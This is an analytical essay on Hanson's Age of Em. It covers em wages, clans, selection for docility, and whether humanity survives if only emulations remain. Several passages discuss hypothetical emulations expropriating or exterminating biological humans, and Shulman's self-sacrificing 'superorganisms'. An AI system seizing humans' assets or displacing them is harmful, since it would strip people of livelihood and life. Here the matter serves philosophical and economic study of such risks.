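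Hanson's formula for the wage in any type of job adds the rent and running costs of the hardware, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Ems copied on a huge scale have an advantage because they share the training cost. If it cost $1 million to train a lawyer, each of a thousand copies would have to earn back $1,000, but each of a billion copies would have to earn back only a tenth of a cent. Hanson expects a few main suppliers to dominate each labour market, as in many product markets now.

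Small differences in productivity would decide who those suppliers were. When wages barely cover the rent on a computer, an em that gets slightly less done in an hour cannot pay it. Carl Shulman argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that even a modest productivity advantage could let a new lineage outbid its competitors for hardware. Today the second-best surgeon has plenty of work because the best one can be in only one operating theatre at a time, but copies of an em surgeon could work in all of them at once.

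People who disliked these terms could refuse to become ems, but this would not stop the process. According to Hanson, a few dozen capable volunteers could fill the whole economy with copies of themselves.

The copies of one original would make up a clan. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than any other group, so clans might become the strongest unit of social organisation. A clan could govern itself, negotiate with other clans over which laws apply to their disputes, and invest for its members. It could also give unusually good advice, because an em considering a job change could learn how the same move had worked out for thousands of others with her temperament and childhood.

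Most members of a clan would never have copies of their own. An em that works for eight hours and then ends needs a third as much hardware per hour of work as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. Hanson thinks this saving is so large that most em workers would be short-lived copies. Some could retire instead of ending, running at a slow speed that costs little. A clan would therefore have a few long lines of descent, which accumulated training and experience, and an enormous number of copies that lasted a working day.

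### Doubling every month at a thousand times human speed

Hanson's working figure for the em economy's doubling time is one month, compared with about fifteen years for the world economy today. In a 2016 review on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the two estimates from the book that support this figure and calls both "astoundingly weak".

One estimate starts from 3D printers that can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took equally long, a printer could copy itself in about a week, and if it took ten times as long, in about five weeks. The second estimate is based on the large jumps in growth rate when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming. Another jump of similar size would cut the economy's doubling time to between a week and a month.

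Caplan objects that real economies are full of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation and scarce natural resources, and that humans would have to do, at human speed, anything ems did badly. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the earlier jumps. He agrees that obstacles might delay the em economy, but says his book is about what happens once a place has overcome them. He argues that any city or nation that did so might quickly dominate the rest.

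The evidence that an em economy could double every month is weak. A printer is a single machine, and it depends on mines, power stations and chip factories that nobody has shown could double in a few weeks. The historical estimate is based on two earlier jumps in the growth rate. But ems could be concentrated in a few clans even in a much slower economy, because that concentration depends on copies being cheap and on employers choosing among them by cost.

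Hanson derives the typical speed of an em from the economy's growth rate. He assumes that jobs change about as fast as the economy doubles, and an em would not want its skills to go out of date mid-career. To fit a career of about a century into the month the economy takes to double, an em would have to run roughly a thousand times faster than a human.

Ems running much faster than that would notice delays when they talked to others across their own city. Humans take about a tenth of a second to react, and in that time light could reach anyone on Earth, so two people with a good enough connection need not notice the distance. An em at a thousand times human speed would react in a ten-thousandth of a second, in which light travels 30 kilometres. (Hanson puts it at about 40.) Running faster would also cost more, since doubling an em's speed doubles the cost of its hardware.

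At these rates, the age of em would last a year or two of calendar time, but a typical em would experience it as one or two thousand years. Hanson does not claim to know what would come next.

### Family trees that never join

If a trillion ems came from a thousand originals, each original would have a billion ems on average. Reaching a billion from a single em takes about 30 doublings. With some eight billion people alive, roughly one in eight million would be an original. Hanson told John Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that most ems would come from "a few hundred humans". If there were 300 originals, they would be one person in 27 million. Hanson added that he was already too old to start a successful clan.

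Thirty doublings in a year or two is one every 12 to 24 days, so the number of ems grows faster than the economy. This fits the rest of the scenario, because wages fall to subsistence when the population outgrows the economy.

Ordinary family trees spread very differently. If a woman and her descendants all had two children, and none of her descendants married each other, she would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 generations, more than the number of people now alive. In practice, many of her descendants would marry one another long before then, usually without knowing they were related. Even so, anyone with descendants that far in the future is likely to have a great many.

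According to Hawks's *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?*, the most recent common ancestor of a population that mates at random lived about log₂*N* generations ago, where *N* is the size of the population. That is 20 generations for a million people and 33 generations, or about a thousand years, for eight billion. So if the population stayed at its present size and mated at random, at least one person alive now would be an ancestor of everyone living a thousand years from now.

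People do not mate at random, because oceans, languages and social groups keep them apart. Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, built two models that included such barriers and still found a recent common ancestor. Zimmer (2004), in *More on Common Ancestors*, quotes co-author Steve Olson's explanation that nobody has to travel far. Olson wrote that it is enough for people in one village to occasionally have children with people in the next, because exponential growth then connects distant populations.

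Accounts of the study give different dates for the common ancestor. Zimmer gives 2,300 years ago, a Yale University release reprinted by the Swedish Finn Historical Society gives about 3,000, and Hopkin's *Nature* news item *Human populations are tightly interwoven* (2004) gives 3,500. The dates may differ because they come from different models, and anything more precise than "a few thousand years" isn't justified.

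That date is for a single person, or perhaps a couple. At some point further back, everybody then alive was either an ancestor of all living humans or an ancestor of none. The Yale release places that point several thousand years ago. It also quotes Joseph Chang's forecast that within two thousand years, everyone on Earth will probably descend from most people alive today.

Most people would not get that second chance with ems. Each em comes from one earlier em, and the first in the line comes from one human, so two clans have no members in common however large they grow. Hanson says in *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post about Shulman's paper, that there may be no easy way to merge even two copies of the same person once they have adapted to different tasks. A man whose brain nobody scanned would have no em line for his neighbour's em descendants to marry into, so he could not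 gain em descendants later that way.

Copying would also give far fewer people a share in the distant future than sexual reproduction tends to, but each share would be much larger. After 33 generations, a genetic ancestor's expected contribution to each descendant is less than one of the genome's 6 billion bases, so most of her descendants would have inherited none of her DNA. An em's original would contribute the entire scan to each of a billion copies.

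Other people could be connected to the ems as ancestors of the originals. Including parents and grandparents does not widen the group much, since a thousand people have at most 2,000 parents and 4,000 grandparents. But a farmer who lived several thousand years ago, before the point at which all living humans share the same ancestors, is an ancestor of every original if she is an ancestor of anyone alive. She would be linked to every clan, though probably only by genealogy, since most or all of the originals would have inherited none of her DNA. A childless neighbour of one of the originals would not have even a genealogical link.

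Someone living now might also hope that a child or grandchild would be scanned later. Hanson's scenario leaves almost no time for that, because a baby conceived on the first day of a two-year em era would be about fifteen months old when it ended. The hope is more realistic if Caplan is right about growth. An economy growing twice as fast as today's would double every seven and a half years, so 30 doublings would take 225 years.

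Finally, Hanson's figures describe only most ems, and even one per cent of a trillion ems would be ten billion, enough for one em of everyone alive. Hanson suggests that ems might charitably offer humans the chance to become ems. But an em that depended on charity would have trouble paying for copies of itself, and anyone who accepted a destructive scan would have to give up their biological life.

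Hanson calls ems the reader's "descendants", but Caplan thinks that almost everyone, including Caplan himself, would use the word for their biological descendants. On Hanson's own numbers, a particular reader has about a one in eight million chance of founding one of the large clans, so his usage is accurate only if it means the descendants of humanity collectively.

### Whether employers would copy the docile

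Caplan accepts that employers would copy very few people but argues that, contrary to what Hanson imagines, they would choose the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Hanson predicts how ems would behave mainly by analogy with humans. If Caplan is right, ems would resemble humanity very poorly, and most of the book's detail about their friendships, politics and customs would be wrong.

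Caplan thinks slavery would make this worse. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson reports Caplan's argument that most people would not see ems as human, and neither would the law. The humans who controlled the first copying would follow their self-interest in deciding whose brains to use and what conditions the copies woke up in. Caplan adds that owners could threaten ems with pain or deletion. He notes that the fear of being executed for failure was a powerful motivator for Stalin's nuclear scientists.

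Hanson replies that workers have long varied in how hard they work and how submissive they are. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week, and employees in rich countries today accept being ranked more openly than most foragers or farmers would have. We still understand such people by analogy with ourselves, so he thinks we could understand somewhat more submissive ems the same way.

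His more important reply is about productivity. He and Caplan agree that competition would favour whichever minds got the most done, so the best evidence should come from the most productive people alive. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson says that those he knows are not remotely robot-like. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work, not with creativity, persuasion or initiative. Hanson also argues that slavery is not very profitable when wages are near subsistence, because a slave costs about as much to keep as a free worker costs to hire. Since the first scans would destroy the brain, the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment or be killed against their will.

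Caplan had said that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan judged 80% of the claims on them wrong. Hanson reviewed the same list, dropped four items that he thought Caplan had misread or not really judged, and counted 12 disagreements out of 19, or 63%. Half of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, an assumption the exercise cannot test.

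Hanson summarised the literature on slavery for this debate, but the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) wrote in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of Hanson's statements were wrong and others were open to dispute. Hanson's argument about consent applies only at the start, because once a file existed, its owner could copy it without asking anyone. Hanson himself expects thieves to try to steal ems and enslave them.

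Overall, Hanson has the better evidence about what makes people productive in skilled jobs, and Caplan could not point to a group of docile workers who outperform everyone else. But today's most productive people work for large rewards and can quit. The em economy would need people who do equally good work for subsistence pay and would agree to end after eight hours if the job required it. Hanson concedes there would be some selection for people who peacefully accept such terms.

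With selection this severe, even a weak tendency would have a large effect. If productivity as an em followed a bell curve and employers took the top one person in eight million, the originals would be more than five standard deviations above the average. If docility had a correlation of only 0.2 with productivity, they would on average be about one standard deviation more docile than the general population, or more docile than about 85% of people. With a correlation of −0.2, they would be less docile by about the same amount. Real traits may not follow a bell curve so far from the middle, and nobody has measured this correlation for ems. Still, the calculation suggests how both men could be partly right. Each em might be well within the human range, as Hanson expects, while the population as a whole was nothing like a cross-section of humanity.

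### How clans could drift from their originals

After the originals are chosen, selection would continue through competition among clans and among the copies within each clan. Shulman describes how an employer might save an em's state regularly, find the state in which it worked best, and start every short job with a copy of that state. The employer would delete the copy afterwards and use the hardware for a fresh one. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times over on tasks that take less than an hour.

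A clan could experiment with training by teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keeping the best performers as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest. At a thousand times human speed, a year of training would take less than nine hours, so a clan could run a thousand such rounds in one calendar year. Experimenters could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most of these changes to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive, and only the ems with those changes would be copied.

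All of this is easier if the ems do not object to deletion, so Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, which are groups of related ems whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Some people already have views that could lead them to accept deletion. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters might regard it as no worse than forgetting an evening, if a copy from the night before carried on. A soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take over her commitments.

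If ems who don't fear deletion outcompete those who do, nearly all ems will eventually believe that they survive in their copies. Their agreement would be very poor evidence that they do, because competition would have removed those who disagreed.

Shulman's methods could also prevent drift. If a clan always starts new copies from the same saved state and deletes them before their values can change, the billionth copy is as close to the original as the first. That could keep a clan's loyalties fixed for as long as its members wanted, but the saved state might already be the product of many rounds of selection and editing.

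Hanson doubts that superorganisms would become very large. Contracts and property rights already let people who do not share values work together, and ems could agree to the terms of their lives before anyone created them. Copies made from one saved state would be worse at specialised jobs than copies that had adapted to those jobs. Evolution and culture have also long shaped human minds for loyal teamwork, so he suspects that pushing loyalty much further would weaken something else, such as mental agility. He accepts that copies of the same trained em would find it easier to share values, so his disagreement with Shulman is mainly about scale.

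In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined a bleaker outcome in which uploads hand over more and more of their mental work to standard modules that do it better, until the resulting systems are very productive but no longer conscious. In Shulman's summary, unrestrained competition could largely eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each step would only have to pay slightly better than refusing it, and at subsistence wages an em that refused might be unable to afford its hardware. Shulman hopes that ems would see the danger and coordinate to stop it, and he suggests choosing and testing the earliest ones with great care.

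Hanson expects changes to come gradually. Most edits would be small and would make ems better at existing jobs and social relationships, so minds and institutions would change together. Later, as engineers learned to separate parts of an em's brain and understood how they worked, they might build those parts into other robots. A machine could then use one person's sense of direction and another person's judgement of faces in a program otherwise unrelated to either of them.

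Em lines would first merge in such a machine. It would descend causally from several originals, each in one respect, and a component that everybody found useful might end up in more machines than any whole clan could fill. The person it came from might in that sense have trillions of descendants with no memory of her life. Only people whose brains had been scanned could contribute to this merging.

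### Biological humans as owners

The people with no em descendants would own most of the em economy, at least at first, because humans own everything it would grow from. Hanson compares them to retirees and expects them to live on investment income, mainly outside the hot, crowded em cities. They could not live on wages, since an em would do almost any job for less than it costs to feed a person.

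If the economy doubled every month, an investment that kept pace would turn $1,000 into about $4.1 million in a year. Hanson says that people without shares, land, patents or other assets would depend on charity, and that in a world where robots do all the work, people without assets, insurance or charity could starve. For most people, whether they owned assets when the boom began could matter far more than whether they had em descendants.

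Caplan objects to Hanson's description of these humans as marginalised. He argues that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Hanson answers that many people in his audiences mind no longer being at the centre of events, even when they understand that humans would be rich. Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly, whereas Caplan thinks ems would be slaves who owned nothing, leaving humans with all the income.

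Ems could take humans' property, but Hanson gives reasons to hope that they would not. We don't rob our retirees, partly because we have ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Ems would use the same system as humans, and many would have ties to living humans. Slow, retired ems would be vulnerable in the same ways as humans, which would make them useful allies.

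Caplan replies that ems would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, he says, the chance over that year would be around 40%.

If the risk is the same in every generation, the chance of expropriation within *n* generations is 1 − 0.995^*n*. Caplan's figure is correct for 100 generations, or 2,500 years at 25 years each. But Hanson's typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human, so it experiences only 1,000 years in a calendar year. The result therefore depends on how long an em generation is.

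| Length of an em generation, in years the em experiences | Generations per calendar year | Chance of expropriation in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 39% |
| 25 | 40 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% |

A 25-year generation suits humans, who need that long to grow up and have children. Ems wake up as adults and have careers of a century or more, so the bottom row may suit them better. The 0.5% is also only an illustration. Caplan's general point still holds, because a risk that seems small to ems in each of their generations could add up quickly for humans, who would have little time to notice that anything was wrong. Hanson does not really dispute this. He replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee, and he has put the chance that ems would exterminate mankind within a year at no more than 30%.

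Caplan offers the calculation as a consequence of Hanson's assumptions. He does not expect the expropriation to happen, because he thinks employers would have selected ems for docility. That docility would make ems a poor likeness of humanity, but it would also make them safe for the humans who owned them. If Hanson is right that ems would have ordinary human ambitions and resentments, they would preserve much more of human nature, including a readiness to overthrow owners who do no work.

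## Whether humanity continues if only emulations remain

Biological humans might not outlast the era of emulations that Hanson describes. Emulations could seize the assets that people live on. People could also die out peacefully, if each generation chose emulation until nobody was left to have children. Emulations would then be the only beings with human memories, languages and family ties. Whether humanity would still exist depends on what "humanity" means, and philosophers who write about extinction disagree about that.

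### What could count as humanity

In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts with a dictionary definition of humanity as all living human beings collectively. Biologists call every member of the genus *Homo* human, but only *Homo sapiens* survives, so by this definition humanity ends when the last *Homo sapiens* dies. Emulations would continue humanity only if they belonged to the species, and they probably would not.

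Nick Bostrom proposed a much broader definition in 2013, "Earth-originating intelligent life". He saw no reason to think that the boundaries of a biological species match what we have reason to value. An emulation qualifies because it is intelligent and comes from Earth. But taken literally, the definition requires no connection to us. If the last person died tomorrow and octopuses evolved human-level intelligence fifty million years later, the octopuses would qualify too.

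In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord uses "humanity" for human beings because they are the only creatures we know of that respond to moral reasons, but he adds that the word should also cover any new moral agents we "somehow give rise to". In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres quotes a similar definition by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones.

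These two definitions could give different answers about an emulation without experiences. Ruth's emulation would weigh reasons, keep promises and apologise for behaving badly, so it might be a moral agent in Ord's sense. But many people would say that something unable to suffer or enjoy anything has a lower moral status than a person. If they are right, it would not be human in Greaves and MacAskill's sense.

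Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing". This excludes emulations, whatever they can do or feel.

"Extinction" is also ambiguous. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes three relevant kinds. Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out forever. Final extinction happens if it also leaves no successors. Normative extinction happens if it leaves successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. If only emulations remained, terminal extinction would have happened but final extinction would not. Normative extinction would also have happened if the emulations had no experiences, which nobody could discover by asking them.

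Extinction is terminal only if it is permanent, and emulations might be able to reverse it. In a 2016 comment on Econlib, a reader named Peter Gerdes asked whether people could go extinct once ems existed. He thought assembling a human genome and making synthetic sperm and egg cells would be much easier than scanning a brain. Storage would not be an obstacle. At 1.5 gigabytes each, the genomes of eight billion people would fill about 12 exabytes, less than a hundredth of the space needed for detailed images of one human brain. But someone would have to want to bring biological humans back, and someone would have to raise the first children in a world without human adults.

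In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025), Torres complains that broad definitions of humanity are a linguistic trick. Most people take "human extinction" to mean the end of our species, so they may agree that we should avoid it without realising that the person they agree with would be content for the species to disappear if the right successors replaced it. The warning is useful because a campaign against "human extinction" could unite people who want opposite things. But "trick" is unfair to Bostrom, Ord, Greaves and MacAskill, who all state their definitions openly, and the warning doesn't show that the narrow definition is better.

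### Why Finneron-Burns requires human bodies

Finneron-Burns reaches her definition of humanity by rejecting two simpler ones. She begins with three catastrophes that people would survive but humanity, in her view, would not. In the first, the only survivors are one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, which ends complex language, art and science. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a brutal world government. She argues that people who fear extinction would probably find these outcomes just as troubling, so humanity cannot simply be a collection of living human beings.

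Another way to define humanity is by what people do and enjoy, including reasoning, making art and discoveries, and living well together. Johann Frick imagines successive generations of humans with no knowledge of those who came before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. By contrast, a world of emulations could keep our entire history and culture while losing the species.

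Finneron-Burns points out that under this second definition, which is based on abilities and achievements, humanity could continue without people. She imagines that we all upload our minds to machines, which continue to reason, make discoveries and feel emotions. The uploaded minds might flourish more than we do, since they would not catch diseases and might have far less work to do. Someone who opposed extinction only because it would prevent happy lives or end science and art would have no reason to object to this outcome.

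She suspects that many people would complain anyway, because they want human beings to be the ones doing these things. They then have to explain why human bodies matter apart from what people do with them. To help them, she borrows a distinction from Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006) between what matters objectively, from the point of view of the cosmos, and what matters to us. Whether a human or a robot composes a symphony makes no difference objectively, but it may matter to us because we feel kinship with our own kind.

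She concludes that humanity should mean human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it would end if emulations replaced us, even if they could do everything we can. She adds that this would be no better than human extinction. That does not follow from her definition, because a future with reason, culture and flourishing but no human bodies could be much better than a future with none of these.

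Finneron-Burns's treatment of the wretched world also has an odd implication. If people overthrew the brutal government and began to flourish again, then on her view humanity would have gone extinct and come back, even though the same people had been alive throughout. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived but its existence became much less valuable. She considers this possibility when she asks whether Frick thinks flourishing is part of what humanity is or only part of what makes it worth preserving. If flourishing is only part of humanity's value, one could still hold that humanity needs bodies to continue, but that claim would need a separate defence.

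### Whether kinship needs a reason

Finneron-Burns defends her view by appealing to kinship. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* (2025), Andrea Sauchelli objects that a feeling of kinship should guide rational choices, such as which policies to adopt, only if there is a strong enough reason for it to matter to us. Finneron-Burns gives no such reason. This is a serious objection, because people have also felt kinship with their own race and indifference to others, and few philosophers would accept racial kinship as grounds for deciding whose survival counts.

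The best reply is that reasons have to stop somewhere, and attachment to particular beings is a respectable place to stop. A father who pulls his own daughter out of a river before a stranger's child does not need to prove that she is more talented. Samuel Scheffler, whom Torres quotes, sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to persist. If we value human beings themselves, and not just what they produce, equally productive replacements would not give us what we want.

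Sauchelli relies on a similar attachment. He writes that we care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own, and he assumes that this self-interest is enough to justify the concern. If he can start from attachment to "us", Finneron-Burns can reasonably ask why she may not start from attachment to our kind. The comparison with race still has some force, but someone can feel kinship with humans without contempt for anyone else, and can want *Homo sapiens* to continue while still treating emulations well.

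This reply shows that we may favor our own kind, but it doesn't show that only beings with human bodies belong to it. Ruth's daughter might feel closer to Ruth's emulation than to a stranger on another continent. If most families felt that way, Williams's distinction would support counting emulations as part of humanity. Scheffler's examples of what would vanish with us give this view mixed support. They include beautiful singing, graceful dancing, intimate friendship and hilarious jokes. Emulations could carry on the friendships and the jokes, but they would need at least a virtual body to dance.

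Appealing to what matters to us has another difficulty. Once the last biological human had died, only emulations would be left for anything to matter to, at least if they had experiences. They would start with their originals' attachments, and so with their originals' views on whether humanity had survived. An emulation of someone who agreed with Finneron-Burns might wake up believing that humanity was over, while an emulation of someone who disagreed would think it had survived.

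### Starting from what we are

Sauchelli prefers to settle who belongs to humanity without first asking what is valuable about it. He begins with the question "What am I?", which philosophers have answered with "an organism" and "a mind", among others. He then takes "we", "us" and "humanity" to refer to the same beings, so anything with our nature can be one of us, and humanity is extinct when no such beings are left.

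Sauchelli wants an account broad enough to include some of our distant descendants but narrow enough to exclude dangerous AI systems. Animalism, in its usual form, holds that we are organisms of the species *Homo sapiens*. It excludes AI systems, which are not organisms, but it also excludes emulations, so on this view humanity ends when the last biological human dies. It may also exclude too many of our descendants. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage leads people to evolve until biologists rightly classify them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy our books and improve on our technology, and few people would say that humanity had died out.

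An animalist can widen the definition of humanity to include *Homo sapiens* and any other biological organisms properly related to it. The relation would include ancestry and perhaps also cultural inheritance. An emulation would not qualify, however much culture it inherited, because it is not an organism.

Sauchelli raises two problems for this wider version. First, "*Homo sapiens* or anything suitably related" is an open-ended list, which seems a strange way to describe what any of us fundamentally is. Second, he imagines an emergency in which the environment suddenly deteriorates, and people can stay alive only by gradually replacing everything except their nervous systems, or the upper parts of their brains, with machinery. Later they might return to biological bodies. The wider animalist has to say that humanity went extinct when people replaced their bodies, even though everyone remembers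 living through it all. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about existential risk would disagree.

Those who disagree would do better with a psychological view, on which we are minds or selves that happen to have human bodies and could continue to exist without them. Someone who expects to survive as an emulation therefore cannot consistently define humanity as a set of organisms. But whether a psychological view includes emulations depends on what minds need. An accurate emulation can be one of us if functionalism is true, but not if our kind of consciousness requires a biological nervous system. Sauchelli is not yet convinced that digital systems could have that kind of consciousness.

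Psychological views also imply some unfamiliar ways for humanity to end. Sauchelli points out that if our survival depends on continuity of memory, an event that erased everyone's memories could threaten our existence even if it left every body healthy. A careless programme of universal emulation could do the same. If modellers filled the gaps in each scan with averages for the species, billions of emulations might wake up with ordinary human abilities but without the memories of the people who were scanned.

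Sauchelli's method leaves a gap because humanity does not survive in the way that a person does. Almost everyone now alive will be dead in 120 years, but nobody would call that extinction, because new people will have taken their place. So even if Olson is right that no emulation is the same person as its original, emulations might continue humanity as new members, as children do. To rule this out, an animalist must claim that only organisms can ever join humanity, which does not follow from the claim that all its present members are organisms.

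Sauchelli could answer that "us" simply means beings with our nature, not members of a particular group. But then descent would no longer matter. A machine with the right kind of mind would be one of us even if nobody had copied it from a human brain, and an emulation without such a mind would not be one of us, however accurate the copy.

### What Hanson and Caplan thought the loss would be worth

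Someone could agree that humanity had ended and still think the future had gone well. Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib on 13 June 2016 to rate three possibilities from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): the Earth as it is, the age of em as Hanson's book describes it, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within one calendar year.

Hanson answered the same day. He protested that his values should not affect how people judged a book about facts. He took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, so he read the first as describing a future in which no ems or other AI ever appear and humans continue until they die out naturally. He gave that future a 2. He gave a 5 to reaching the em stage with a decent chance of continuing beyond it, and a 4.9 to the same outcome if biological humans died out a year later.

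In his response on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he was not at all worried about robots wiping out mankind, but that if they did, it would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and even an infinite population of ems would not mitigate it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson did not try to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

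In the first of two replies in the comments, Hanson said that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think consciousness or moral value requires a body containing many atoms with exactly eight protons. Those are oxygen atoms, which make up most of the body's weight. Hanson called this view a "bizarrely numerological moral theory".

That is a good reply to anyone who values organic matter for its own sake, but Caplan has better options that don't depend on valuing it that way. Searle and Seth base their doubts that a computer could have experiences on what living tissue does, not on which elements it contains. Caplan's own view seems to depend on whether ems would be conscious. In an earlier post on Econlib, he wrote that Hanson's lack of interest in biological humans would make sense only if ems were literally conscious. Even if they were, Caplan could take Finneron-Burns's position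 that their lives have value but they are not our kind.

Hanson's second reply was that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is. He is right that a small fraction of a huge amount can be huge, so the extinction could be the worst thing that had ever happened, as Caplan says, and still subtract only 0.1 from a score that covers all of future history. They therefore disagree less about the size of the harm than Caplan's outrage suggests.

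Hanson and Caplan still disagree sharply about whether anything could make up for the extinction of biological humans. On Hanson's scores, an em era that biological humans survive is 3 points better than a future without AI, and their extinction would cancel only a thirtieth of that gain. Suppose a government could choose between two plans, and that failure of either would mean a future without AI. The first plan has a 50% chance of reaching an em era that spares biological humans, and the second has a 52% chance of reaching one that kills them all. If we treat the scores as values that can be averaged, the second plan is slightly better, at about 3.51 compared with 3.5. Caplan would presumably reject the second plan whatever its chance of success.

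Hanson did not propose such a trade. He gave the numbers quickly in reply to a blog post, and they measure only how good the future would be. Most people would object to the second plan because it kills eight billion people without their consent, and that objection would apply even if the resulting world scored a perfect 10.

### Four ways the future could go

The different answers are easiest to compare across four cases. In the first, emulations live beside biological humans. In the second, everyone chooses a destructive scan. In the third, a thousand people become emulations and everyone else dies. In the fourth, someone scans the whole population by force. The last three leave no biological humans. The table assumes that the emulations are accurate and have experiences, and its main rows state whether humanity continues.

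| Definition of humanity | Emulations beside living humans | Everyone emulated by choice | A thousand emulated, the rest die | Everyone emulated by force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The species *Homo sapiens* (also ordinary animalism) | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Homo sapiens* and related organisms (wider animalism) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
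| Humans and new moral agents we give rise to (Ord) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Humans and descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing (Finneron-Burns) | Yes, if the living humans flourish | No | No | No |
| Minds like ours, in any material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minds like ours that need a biological nervous system | Yes | No | No | No |
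| *Kind of extinction, in Torres's terms* | None | Terminal | Terminal | Terminal |
| *Did anyone suffer a wrong?* | Depends on how each group treats the other | Not if the choice was free and informed | Depends on why the rest died | Yes |

If emulations had no experiences, Bostrom's answer would still be "yes", Ord's "yes" would be doubtful, and Greaves and MacAskill's would probably change to "no" in the last three columns. The row for minds in any material would also change if consciousness is essential to us. Torres would add normative extinction to the last three columns if successors ought to be conscious.

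None of these definitions distinguishes emulation by choice from emulation by force, because both leave the same beings in existence. Telling them apart requires Torres's distinction between Going Extinct, the process by which a species disappears, and Being Extinct, the condition that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it causes suffering or cuts lives short against people's will. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that nothing else about extinction is bad. Others think the condition is a further loss. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

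If everyone chose emulation, a person who shares Torres's view would find nothing bad in the outcome, even though the species would be gone. Finneron-Burns could agree without giving up her definition. In an earlier paper that Torres quotes, Finneron-Burns considers contractualism, a moral theory that judges actions by principles nobody could reasonably reject. She observes that, under this theory, extinction is not wrong if it has no involuntary bad effects on the interests of people alive at the time.

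But the condition that the choice be free and informed is hard to meet. Small children cannot consent. The last few holdouts might agree only because the schools, hospitals and shops around them had closed. An informed choice would also require people to know whether they would survive, which philosophers cannot tell them. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres quotes Massimo Pigliucci, who describes uploading as a technologically sophisticated form of suicide. If he is right, a company that sold uploading to everyone as a way to live forever would have tricked them into killing themselves.

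Those who believe extinction brings further losses would have to ask which of them remain if emulations carry on. Some fear that extinction would leave great projects unfinished, such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, but emulations could finish them. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that the dead would die a second time when nobody was left to remember them. Emulations, if they had experiences, would remember their parents and grandparents as well as the originals did. They could not preserve the species itself, so the remaining loss is the one Finneron-Burns cares about.

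If a thousand people became emulations and everyone else died, 99.99999% of the population would be lost. Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only the death of everyone destroys the whole future. Whether the thousand emulations would prevent that greater loss depends on whether their future counts as humanity's. If it does, the disaster would be closer to a genocide than to the end of humanity, as Torres says of a similar case in which an AI system that counts as "human" kills everyone else. The emulations could keep up their numbers by copying themselves, which requires no genetic diversity. Estimates of the smallest biological population that could sustain itself range from 150 to 40,000, because a smaller group would have too little genetic diversity.

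Whether anyone was wronged in this case depends on how the others died. If an asteroid killed them before technicians could scan more than a thousand brains, perhaps nobody was, although some people might object to how the technicians chose whom to scan. If the thousand released a virus to clear the way for their own copies, they murdered eight billion people, and the survival of humanity would not excuse them. The victims might also suffer in a way that victims of ordinary disasters do not. Torres argues that people who know their whole species is ending can no longer find comfort in the thought that life will go on. Any comfort from the emulations would depend on whether the dying regarded them as their own.

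Forced emulation wrongs everyone, but the nature of the wrong depends on which theory of personal identity is right. Under either theory below, each emulation would wake up with the memory of refusing. If Parfit is right and each person has a single emulation, the attackers have destroyed people's bodies without their consent, but the victims survive as emulations and can demand compensation. If Olson is right, the attackers have killed every human being on Earth. The emulations are then descendants who remember a crime against someone else and would not exist without it.

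## How emulations differ from AI successors

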